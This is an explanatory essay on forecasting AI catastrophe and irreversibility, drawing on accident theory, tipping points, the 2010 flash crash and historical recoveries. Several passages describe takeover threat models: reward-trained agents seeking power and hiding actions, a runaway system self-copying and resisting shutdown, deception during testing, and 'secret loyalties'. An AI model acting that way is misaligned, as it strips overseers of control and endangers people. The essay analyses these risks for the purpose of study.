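# Forecasting whether a sudden AI-driven disruption of society could be irreversible

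## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a sudden disruption from which human society could not recover. Some people who build AI systems and some experienced forecasters take that possibility seriously, and a number of them have estimated its probability. Because nothing like it has ever happened, their estimates rest on judgement, comparison with other disasters and models of how things might go wrong. The estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined, and definitions vary more than the common terms "catastrophe" and "doom" suggest.

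Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026) describes a "meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a footnote, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and says these figures express a subjective belief and do not come from a precise or stable model.

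To score this forecast, a judge needs to know what event counts, what must have caused it, when it must happen by, and how to establish that it cannot be reversed. Christiano is most specific about the cause. AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement produces more and better automated researchers. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Developers now train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Without better alignment, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and then "most people could die".

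The footnote replaces "very near term" with two deadlines, which together show how the estimated risk changes over time. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). Christiano's 15% therefore implies a higher risk in the second and third years, close to 6% in each. Given his disclaimer, the exact figures shouldn't be relied on.

The event is harder to define. "Loss of control" could cover anything from one runaway agent that engineers switch off after a week to the end of human government. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which draws on a literature review, places cases along two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Christiano's word "catastrophic" describes severity and "irreversible" describes persistence, but he sets no threshold for either, so readers supplied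 their own. Chivers (2026), for example, reported the statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, though Christiano had not used the word "extinction".

Christiano gives no test for irreversibility. Suppose that in August 2027 an AI system copies itself onto thousands of servers beyond its developer's reach and disables hospitals and power grids, and that governments need two years to remove it. The forecast would look correct on the first anniversary of the statement but wrong by 2030.

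The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether Christiano has since changed his mind. In an interview published in November as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This need not be a rise from his earlier 4%, which was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms: 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The earlier estimate was also for a different event, "loss of control". And the interview's subtitle, "It would be hard for humanity to recover", describes a less severe outcome than "irreversible".

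### Sudden, severe, irreversible

A disruption is a breakdown in the food, power, payment, medical or government systems a society depends on. It is sudden if it is over before people can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, so suddenness depends on the society as much as on the event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The distinction matters here because a gradual loss leaves time to object, though not necessarily enough.

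Forecasters usually measure suddenness crudely, with a fixed time window. Most of their surveys define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. A disaster that killed 1.5% of the population every year for a decade would not count, even though it would kill about 14% in all. A window based on deaths can also start too late. If people lose the ability to stop an AI system in March and the first deaths come in November, the moment that mattered for recovery was in March, and people may not have noticed it.

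Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far more severe than usual, at the thin end of a probability distribution. Most AI failures will be small, some will be large, and a very few might be enormous. Forecasts of the common failures are little help in predicting the enormous ones.

A change is irreversible if the affected society, with whatever means it still has, does not undo it within a stated time. In everyday speech, people use the word for three claims of quite different strength without distinguishing them.

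Physical irreversibility means that no amount of resources could undo the change, as with extinction. Practical irreversibility means that the change could be undone in principle, but the survivors lack the people, knowledge, energy or power to do it. For example, a few million survivors without factories might be unable to replace a wrecked electricity grid, though an industrial country could. Disempowerment, a state in which humans no longer decide what happens to their societies, would normally count as practically irreversible, because taking control back from AI systems would be physically possible but people might never be strong enough to do it. Dated irreversibility, the most modest claim, means that the change still stands on a given day, such as 31 December 2050.

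A physically irreversible disruption can never be undone, whereas a practically irreversible one lasts only while the survivors lack the means to undo it. Those means can grow over generations, so a claim of practical irreversibility needs a date, and only the dated claim can be checked directly. A ten-year forecast can be scored soon enough, but a country in ruins after ten years may prosper after fifty. A thousand years is closer to what people mean by "irreversible", but nobody now alive will see the result. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this as a general trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly have a debatable bearing on the risk.

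### The outcomes in the questions

Three sets of forecasting questions illustrate the range of thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveys AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong records. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a panel of 272 experts, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the panel's definition of catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them about existential catastrophe and the displacement of humans.

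| Outcome | What has to happen | Must recovery fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | No |
| Catastrophe, MIT panel (IDM) | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | No |
| Catastrophe, 10% threshold (Forecasting Research Institute) | Of everyone living when a five-year window opens, more than a tenth are dead when it closes | No |
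| Extinction | Every human dies | Yes, by definition |
| Existential catastrophe (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction; or, for at least a million years without a break, world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million | Yes |
| Disempowerment (Rosenberg and colleagues) | AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over them as humans had over other species in 2023 | Not stated |

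"Catastrophe" covers a huge range of outcomes here. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five such years would exceed the MIT panel's financial threshold, and the country would continue to function. The 10% threshold now means more than 800 million deaths. Karger and colleagues open their paper with a great-power war in which biological and nuclear weapons kill at least 600 million people. They call it one of the gloomiest scenarios of the century, but 600 million deaths would not meet the 10% threshold.

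Even a death toll on that scale does not necessarily make a catastrophe irreversible. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people and 10% of the world's, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, but Europe recovered. A forecaster could sensibly give a high probability to a catastrophe of this size and a very low one to permanent ruin.

The reverse case matters more for AI. In one scenario, AI systems win legal rights, trade peacefully, and over some years come to own most of the world's productive capital and run its armies. Governments can no longer overrule them, and people might never again decide their own future. This would not count as a catastrophe when measured by deaths, because nobody has died. It would not count under the existential catastrophe question of Rosenberg and colleagues either, because the economy has grown throughout, and output and population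 remain far above the question's limits.

The general definition of existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, would include such a case. A question about "prospects" is hard for a judge to resolve, so limits on output and population are attractive, but they make the target very narrow. A collapse would not count if 50 million subsistence farmers survived it and their descendants took 10,000 years to rebuild industry.

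Questions about disempowerment come closer to the subject, but they also have problems. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants by what year, if ever, they would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans. Outsiders cannot observe whether a participant agrees, and the researchers note that not every participant would regard the displacement as bad. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

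A forecast can depend more on the choice of outcome and time horizon than on anything else. Rosenberg and colleagues assembled two camps whose final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed more than a hundredfold. The same camps gave 30% and 40% for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Public discussion seldom keeps different outcomes and horizons separate. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) points out that "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of AI disaster, refers to extinction for some people and to collapse or loss of control for others. Scribner then lists Elon Musk's p(doom) next to Dario Amodei's estimate of "a catastrophic outcome", as if the two could be compared.

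### Three probabilities in one

One way to keep the parts separate is to split the forecast into a product:

P(irreversible) = P(shock) × P(severe, given shock) × P(no recovery, given severe)

The shock is the initial failure or attack. "Severe" means that the harm from the shock passes a stated threshold, and "no recovery" means that society has not undone the harm by a stated date. The last two factors are conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The product is exact as long as every irreversible outcome under discussion begins with a shock and passes through the severe stage. Slow disempowerment does neither, so it needs a separate estimate.

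Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of a shock within ten years at 20%, the chance that a shock becomes severe at 5%, and the chance that society then fails to recover at 10%. The product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A second forecaster who accepts the first two numbers but puts the chance of no recovery at 50% gets 0.5%, five times higher. Yet both would answer 1% in a survey that covered only the chance of a severe event. A third forecaster who puts the chance of a severe event at 10% and the chance of no recovery at 1% gets the same 0.1% as the first, although their survey answers would differ tenfold.

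*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* already makes a forecast of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It multiplies the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, by the chance that the catastrophe involves loss of control and the chance that it is unrecoverable. The essay labels the result as conditional on loss of control, which seems to be a mistake. Because the chance of loss of control is one of the factors, the product is the chance, given AGI by 2070, of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control.

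Surveys seldom ask about recovery separately. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. The page of a companion question by Tamay links to others on whether the population will fall by 10% within five years and whether a nuclear catastrophe would cut it by 95%. These questions cover shock, cause and severity, but not recovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights from 2026 also contain no question on whether survivors would rebuild. Rosenberg and colleagues do require that recovery fail, but they combine all the factors into a single number, so a low answer could mean that the forecaster thinks collapse is unlikely or that people would recover from it.

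Existing forecasts sometimes allow a partial estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to be irreversible. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave 20% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% to extinction, which suggests that about three in ten catastrophes would end in extinction. The tournament's other group, the superforecasters, gave medians of 9% and 1%, or about one in nine. However, a ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of the forecasters' individual ratios, and it leaves out every future in which people survive without recovering. The gap may exist partly because forecasters have little evidence to use. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* notes that there has been very little research on survival and recovery after a collapse.

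### Some forecasting terms

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Those forecasts looked only months or a few years ahead, so whether the skill carries over to forecasts out to 2100 is an open question.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of comparable cases, called the reference class. The choice of class can determine the answer before anyone counts the cases. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, sceptical and concerned participants both appealed to history. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

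A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved forecasts. If September 2027 arrives without a loss of control, that outcome will be consistent with both Christiano's forecast of 4% and a forecast of 0.04%.

Conditional forecasts also separate a danger from people's response to it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe in a world where AI remains a capable assistant by 2030, and again in one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Christiano similarly made his November forecast conditional, putting the year's risk at significantly more than 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. His September figures are "all-things-considered",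 so they include some chance that developers slow down.

A crux is a question that resolves early and whose answer would change a forecaster's view of a later risk. One of the strongest cruxes Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown.

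## Why are sudden failures of complex systems hard to predict?

Most faults in large systems, such as a stopped pump or a crashed program, do not spread. To estimate the chance that a shock becomes severe, a forecaster has to know which faults will. Engineers, ecologists and financial regulators have had only modest success at predicting this, even for systems they could observe for years.

### Accidents without a single cause

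In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The stuck valve and the ambiguous light were both ordinary faults, but together they misled trained operators.

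The sociologist Charles Perrow built the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) on this case. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them, which Perrow called a system accident.

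Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. A *Book Review* of his work quotes the comparison "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The theory therefore identifies vulnerable systems but does not give a rate of accidents. This makes it hard to test, because forty years without an accident at a plant do not refute it.

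Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations that Perrow's theory implied should have many accidents but that had few, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety to their habits. Staff report small errors and treat them as warnings, crews train constantly, equipment has backups, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. Perrow's side answered that the remedies conflict, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires drilled responses from the centre. They also argued that every backup adds parts that can interact.

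The Berkeley cases show that good management can make accidents much rarer. But aircraft carrier crews refined their habits over decades with equipment that changed slowly. Developers replace AI models every few months, so the people who run them have far less time to learn how they fail.

### When one failure triggers the next

A simple model shows why the size of an accident is so hard to forecast, even for someone who understands how it spreads. Suppose each failure triggers R further failures on average. The first failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

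1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.9 the expected total is 10 failures, and with R = 0.99 it is 100. An engineer who measures R as 0.9 when it is really 0.99 is off by about 9% in R but underestimates the expected total tenfold. A given error in R matters more the closer R is to 1. At R = 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes the expected total by only about 2%.

Measuring R precisely requires observing many failures. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a true mean R of 0.95. After observing 100 failures, an engineer would typically have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.14. If R were 0.76, one initial failure would lead to about 4 failures in total, on average. If it were 1.14, the cascade could continue until nothing was left to fail. Reducing the standard error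 to 0.01 would require about 9,500 observed failures, and few operators would let a dangerous system fail that often.

Even if we knew R exactly, we could not predict the size of the next cascade. With R = 0.99, just over half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but rare, enormous ones raise the average to 100 failures. Such heavy-tailed losses make it hard to estimate risk from past events. With R = 1.1, a cascade in a very large system can grow without limit, yet about 82% of cascades still die out on their own. Operators who saw several die out could wrongly conclude that the system contains its failures.

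The model treats R as fixed, but in real systems R changes as failures spread. When overloaded power lines fail, their load shifts to other lines, which raises R. People who notice the trouble and disconnect equipment lower it.

### Tipping points

Some systems fail suddenly without any chain of separate breakdowns. A shallow lake can be clear and full of plants, or murky and full of algae, and both states can be stable under the same conditions. The plants in a clear lake help keep the water clear, but once algae take over, they block the light that plants need. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review this and similar cases, including coral reefs and grasslands, in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

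The same behaviour appears in a short equation:

dx/dt = p + x − x³

Here x is the state of the lake (negative for clear, positive for murky) and p is the pressure on it, such as fertiliser running off nearby fields. The units are arbitrary. At p = 0 the lake can rest at x = −1 or x = +1, with a dividing line at x = 0. A clear lake recovers from a small disturbance but turns murky if the disturbance pushes x above 0.

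As the pressure rises slowly, the clear state moves a little towards the dividing line, and the dividing line moves towards it. At p ≈ 0.385 they meet and the clear state disappears. At this tipping point, the lake shifts all the way to x ≈ 1.15, even if the last increase in pressure was tiny.

Suppose the farmers then cut their fertiliser until p is back at 0. The lake stays murky, because the murky state is still stable there. It clears only when p falls below −0.385, far below the level at which it turned murky. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. If nobody can get p below −0.385, the change is practically irreversible.

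### Do systems give a warning?

People might also be able to use the equation to see a tipping point coming. Near the clear state, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate α, which falls from 2 at p = 0 to about 0.86 at p = 0.3. The lake then takes more than twice as long to recover because the forces that restore it are weaker, an effect researchers call critical slowing down.

Observers can estimate the lake's recovery rate, α, without disturbing the lake themselves, because weather disturbs it all the time. In the standard approximation, random disturbances of constant strength σ produce fluctuations with variance σ²/(2α), and measurements taken a time Δ apart have a correlation of e^(−αΔ). As α falls, both the variance and the correlation rise. In the example, the variance more than doubles, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.42. *Early-warning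 signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed that such signs might appear in a wide class of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. If so, an observer could detect an approaching threshold without a detailed model of the system.

Much of the early support for early warning signals came from records of past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a flaw in that approach. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing pushed it towards a tipping point. Some populations still collapsed by chance. In those 266 runs, variance and correlation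 tended to rise before the collapse more than they did across the simulations as a whole.

A population collapses by chance only if several bad steps come close together, and a run of bad steps looks like slowing down, the supposed warning sign. These cases are not successful warnings, even though the collapses did happen, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse while the sign was appearing. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to any unusually large fluctuation, whether or not a collapse follows.

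*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) also measured how often the signs mislead. For each of three data sets, Boettiger and Hastings fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 series from each model. They tested whether a trend in variance could be used to tell the two groups apart, and compared this with a method based on which of the two models fits a series better.

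| Data set | Approaching collapses detected, with false alarms held at 5% | False alarms, with detection held at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Variance 25%, model fitting 61% | Variance 49%, model fitting 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | Variance 5.0%, model fitting 34% | Variance 81%, model fitting 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | Variance 5.4%, model fitting 100% | Variance 93%, model fitting 0% |

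Rising variance did about as well as a random guess for the water fleas and the glaciation. This was a favourable test, because the simulated series came from models that met the theory's assumptions. Model fitting worked perfectly on the 121-point glaciation series, but the candidates already included the right kind of model, which nobody can guarantee for an unfamiliar system.

Early warning signals have also mostly performed poorly on field data. Burthe and colleagues examined 126 long records of marine and freshwater life. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), only 16 of their 170 results for variance were correct warnings, while 53% were false alarms and 38% were misses. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of methods on plankton from nine lakes, and most did no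 better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms in 80% of the series in which none was coming.

A more basic problem was that many of the lakes' abrupt changes did not look like the kind of tipping point the equation describes, so theory gave little reason to expect a warning. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), the standard method needs slow and steady pressure towards a threshold, small and simple random disturbances, and plenty of good data. A large random shock, or pressure that rises faster than the system can adjust, can tip a system well before it reaches the threshold.

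Even when the theory of critical slowing down applies, its warning signs may be useless in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied honey bee colonies, which standard models predict will slow down before they collapse. In simulations, the signs became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data. The paper also examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination between collapsing and healthy hives, variance in daily temperatures scored 0.32. The best measure, a falling average temperature, scored 0.66. Variance often rose in the healthy hives too, though ten hives are too few to settle much.

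A lack of warning signs does not mean that a system is safe. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show mathematically that in a system with many interacting parts, stable behaviour in some parts can hide the slowing down in others until just before the threshold. An observer who tracks only the stable parts may see nothing unusual.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

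Financial markets produce far more data than lakes or beehives, and regulators can reconstruct a failure trade by trade. Even so, the two US agencies that investigated the flash crash, which lasted about half an hour, took nearly five months to publish their explanation. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the agencies' report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

The main share indices had already fallen by more than 4% that day, according to the report's summary, which TraderPlanet reproduces. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group used a program designed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

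High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, but they don't hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they had to resell most of what they bought, often to each other. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The reselling raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and because the fund's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster.

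The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, described a final drop of 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second.

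That drop triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still place or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the plunge. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down.

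CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and so leading to the recovery. The timing and the mechanism support this claim, although CME had an interest in making it and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling for five seconds, long enough for buyers to place orders. The pause did not cover the stock exchanges, where some individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

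Watching high-frequency traders for unusual behaviour would have given a supervisor little warning of the 2010 Flash Crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between these traders' buying and price movements did not change when prices collapsed. The danger came from the combination of ordinary trading strategies, an unusually large sale and a thin market.

A study by Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormal values of a measure of one-sided trading in the hours before the crash. That might be a real warning sign, but the prosecutor's fallacy is a risk here too, because the measure's usefulness depends on how often it reaches such levels on days without a crash.

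The flash crash was sudden but reversible. Investors outside the feedback loop still had money and a fair idea of what the shares were worth. Exchanges could also cancel some of the most extreme trades, a remedy that does not exist for physical damage.

### Many AI agents acting at once

The trading programs of 2010 followed narrow rules. Today's AI agents can write software, move money and negotiate with one another, so they can interact in many more ways. Like the trading programs, they act faster than people can follow. Both of Perrow's conditions are therefore likely to hold wherever many agents share a market, network or supply chain.

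Unlike most human workforces, thousands of AI agents may also be copies of the same model, which makes them vulnerable to the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents will fail on a typical day, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, nothing goes wrong on 99 days in 100, and on the other day all 1,000 agents fail. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, and testing any single agent would show the same 1% error rate. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to test whether its agents fail on the same inputs.

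Correlated failures make a cascade worse because it starts with many failures at once. If each failure causes an average of 0.9 more (R = 0.9), one initial failure leads to an expected total of 10, while 1,000 simultaneous failures lead to an expected total of 10,000. Correlation also weakens the backups that high-reliability organisations depend on. A second AI agent that checks the first one's work adds little protection if both run on the same model and share a blind spot.

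The recent research on warning signs gives little reason to expect advance notice. AI agents leave detailed logs, which could provide the good, frequently sampled data that Du Plessis and colleagues say the method needs. But the method also assumes slow, steady pressure, and an AI company can give a new model to millions of users in a day. Proverbio and colleagues say that theory predicts no slowing down for some types of change, including sudden steps like this. Both papers concern natural systems, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference.

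Pausing AI agents might also be harder than pausing E-mini trading was in 2010. All of that trading took place on one exchange, which could stop it automatically, while AI agents run on the servers of many companies in many countries. The agents Christiano worries about might try to avoid being stopped, which no trading program did in 2010.

### Fragility and timing

An engineer can correctly judge that a system is fragile without being able to predict when it will fail. Suppose a system has a constant 5% chance of collapse each year. It will last about 20 years on average, but it has a 23% chance of collapsing within five years and a 36% chance of lasting more than 20. Someone who called it fragile at the start could look prescient or alarmist on the same evidence, depending on when it collapsed.

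Even when warning signs work, they show that a system is losing stability, but not when it will change, by how much, or into what, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time limit. To predict a date from a loss of stability, a forecaster must also assume how the pressure on the system will develop, which for AI depends on what companies and governments decide.

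Evidence of fragility mainly helps estimate how likely a severe outcome is once a shock occurs, P(severe, given shock). It helps much less in estimating the probability of the shock itself, P(shock), which requires a rate or a deadline. The arguments about complexity and coupling can therefore support Christiano's concern, but they don't favor a probability of 4% in a year over 1% or 10%.

People can take some precautions without knowing when a system will fail. Du Plessis and colleagues give the extreme case of a measure that has no downside and helps if the system tips, which people should adopt with or without a warning. CME's five-second pause could interrupt honest trading, but this downside was small, and CME had the pause in place without knowing that it would need it on 6 May.

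## What would stop a society from recovering?

The flash crash reversed within half an hour because investors outside the feedback loop still had money. Recovery from a larger disaster also draws on whatever the disaster spared, such as skilled people, tools, stored food or neighbours able to help. A disruption would be irreversible only if it destroyed nearly all of these or left something in place that stopped people from using them.

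### What earlier recoveries depended on

The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, killed people but left fields, mills and books intact. Kings still collected taxes, and craftsmen still trained apprentices. With workers scarce and land plentiful, many survivors earned more than before. But England's population took more than two centuries to return to its earlier level, so a forecasting question about whether it had recovered by 1450 would have resolved "no".

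By 1945, bombing had wrecked many of the largest cities in Germany and Japan. Both countries still had engineers, literate workers and a lot of usable machinery, and the United States supplied food and money. By the late 1950s, West Germany and Japan were both producing more than before the war. Most people would still say they recovered, even though their wartime regimes did not come back.

The Mycenaean palaces of Greece fell around 1200 BC, and the palace system never returned. Palace scribes had kept accounts in Linear B, a script few other people used. Without palaces, nobody had a reason to train new scribes, and Greece had almost no writing for about four centuries, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

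Roman's *Theories and Models* gives Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity. Mycenaean Greece fits this definition, but Europe after the Black Death does not, because most of its institutions kept working. The plague therefore shows that a society can survive enormous loss of life, but not that it can rebuild after a collapse. *How Worlds Collapse* collects case studies of societies that collapsed or overcame disaster. Haydn Belfield's chapter, *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, connects such history with the danger of permanent ruin, and other chapters link fragility to globalisation and to unequal, extractive hierarchies.

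The historical record may make recovery seem more likely than it is. Only survivors can write history, so the record would contain no human extinctions even if the risk had been high. Earlier collapses were also regional. Greece could borrow an alphabet and Germany could import food, but a global collapse would leave nobody outside it to help. Most people in earlier societies grew food, while only a few in a hundred do in rich countries today. Miners have also used up much of the coal and ore near the surface. However, survivors would find plenty of refined metal in ruined cities and have far more books than the Mycenaeans did.

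Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without permanent ruin, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This connection explains how a collapse could reach everyone and leave no one outside to help, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Some further obstacle would have to last. Unlike the plague, AI could be such an obstacle by actively opposing recovery.

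### Extinction and failure to rebuild

For AI to cause extinction in a single attack, a system or its users would have to obtain a weapon with global reach, use it before anyone could intervene, and kill people even in the most isolated places. The last step is the most likely to fail. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, many of them in hard-to-reach places.

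An AI system that remained active could pursue the survivors or take the land and energy they needed. Kasirzadeh recounts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The least convincing step in this scenario is the earlier one, in which the system gains so much power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system that took instructions so literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it important ones.

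That argument addresses the paperclip case better than it addresses deception. A system that understood it was being tested could behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help developers detect it. Whether detection keeps up with deception matters more here than how many people might survive a first attack.

Permanent collapse requires a longer chain of events. A shock cuts power and transport for months, cities run out of food, and the population falls to what local farming can support. The survivors' children grow up without industrial skills, and every later attempt to restore industry fails. The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that every attempt fails. Suppose people survive in 20 separate regions, each with a 50% chance of failing to rebuild within a thousand years. If the outcomes are independent,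 the chance that all 20 fail is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the outcomes all depend on one obstacle, such as a ruined climate, the chance could be as high as 50%. A forecaster who expects permanent collapse therefore needs to name an obstacle that the regions share.

### AI systems that resist correction

An AI system that still opposed human control could prevent recovery. It would have to acquire aims its operators did not want, spread beyond their reach, defeat attempts to shut it down, and keep itself supplied. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which more computing power makes the system more capable, which in turn brings it more computing power. Suppose a runaway system controls 0.1% of the world's computing power and doubles its share every month. After six months it has 6.4%, which might still look manageable, but three months later it has just over half. A response that takes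 three months to organise would therefore have to begin while the system's share is still small.

For now, a hostile AI system's greatest weakness is probably its need for supplies and maintenance. Chips wear out, power stations need fuel, and people do most of the repairs. As long as the system depends on human workers, they could cut off its fuel, parts and repairs by refusing to work for it. But the system might pay or deceive enough of them to keep running, and robots could eventually replace them. People might also hesitate to shut down computers that their own hospitals and water supplies relied on.

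Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to limit a system before it reaches that point. Operators can give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures are most useful early on, because a circuit breaker does little against a system that has already copied itself onto computers without one.

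### A regime made durable by AI

Dictatorships have ended when leaders died, soldiers refused orders, citizens rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken several of these checks. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse to shoot. Automated forces would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance might let the state stop protests before they began. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several mechanisms for an AI-enabled coup, including "secret loyalties", which are hidden objectives that make a system favour a particular person or group.

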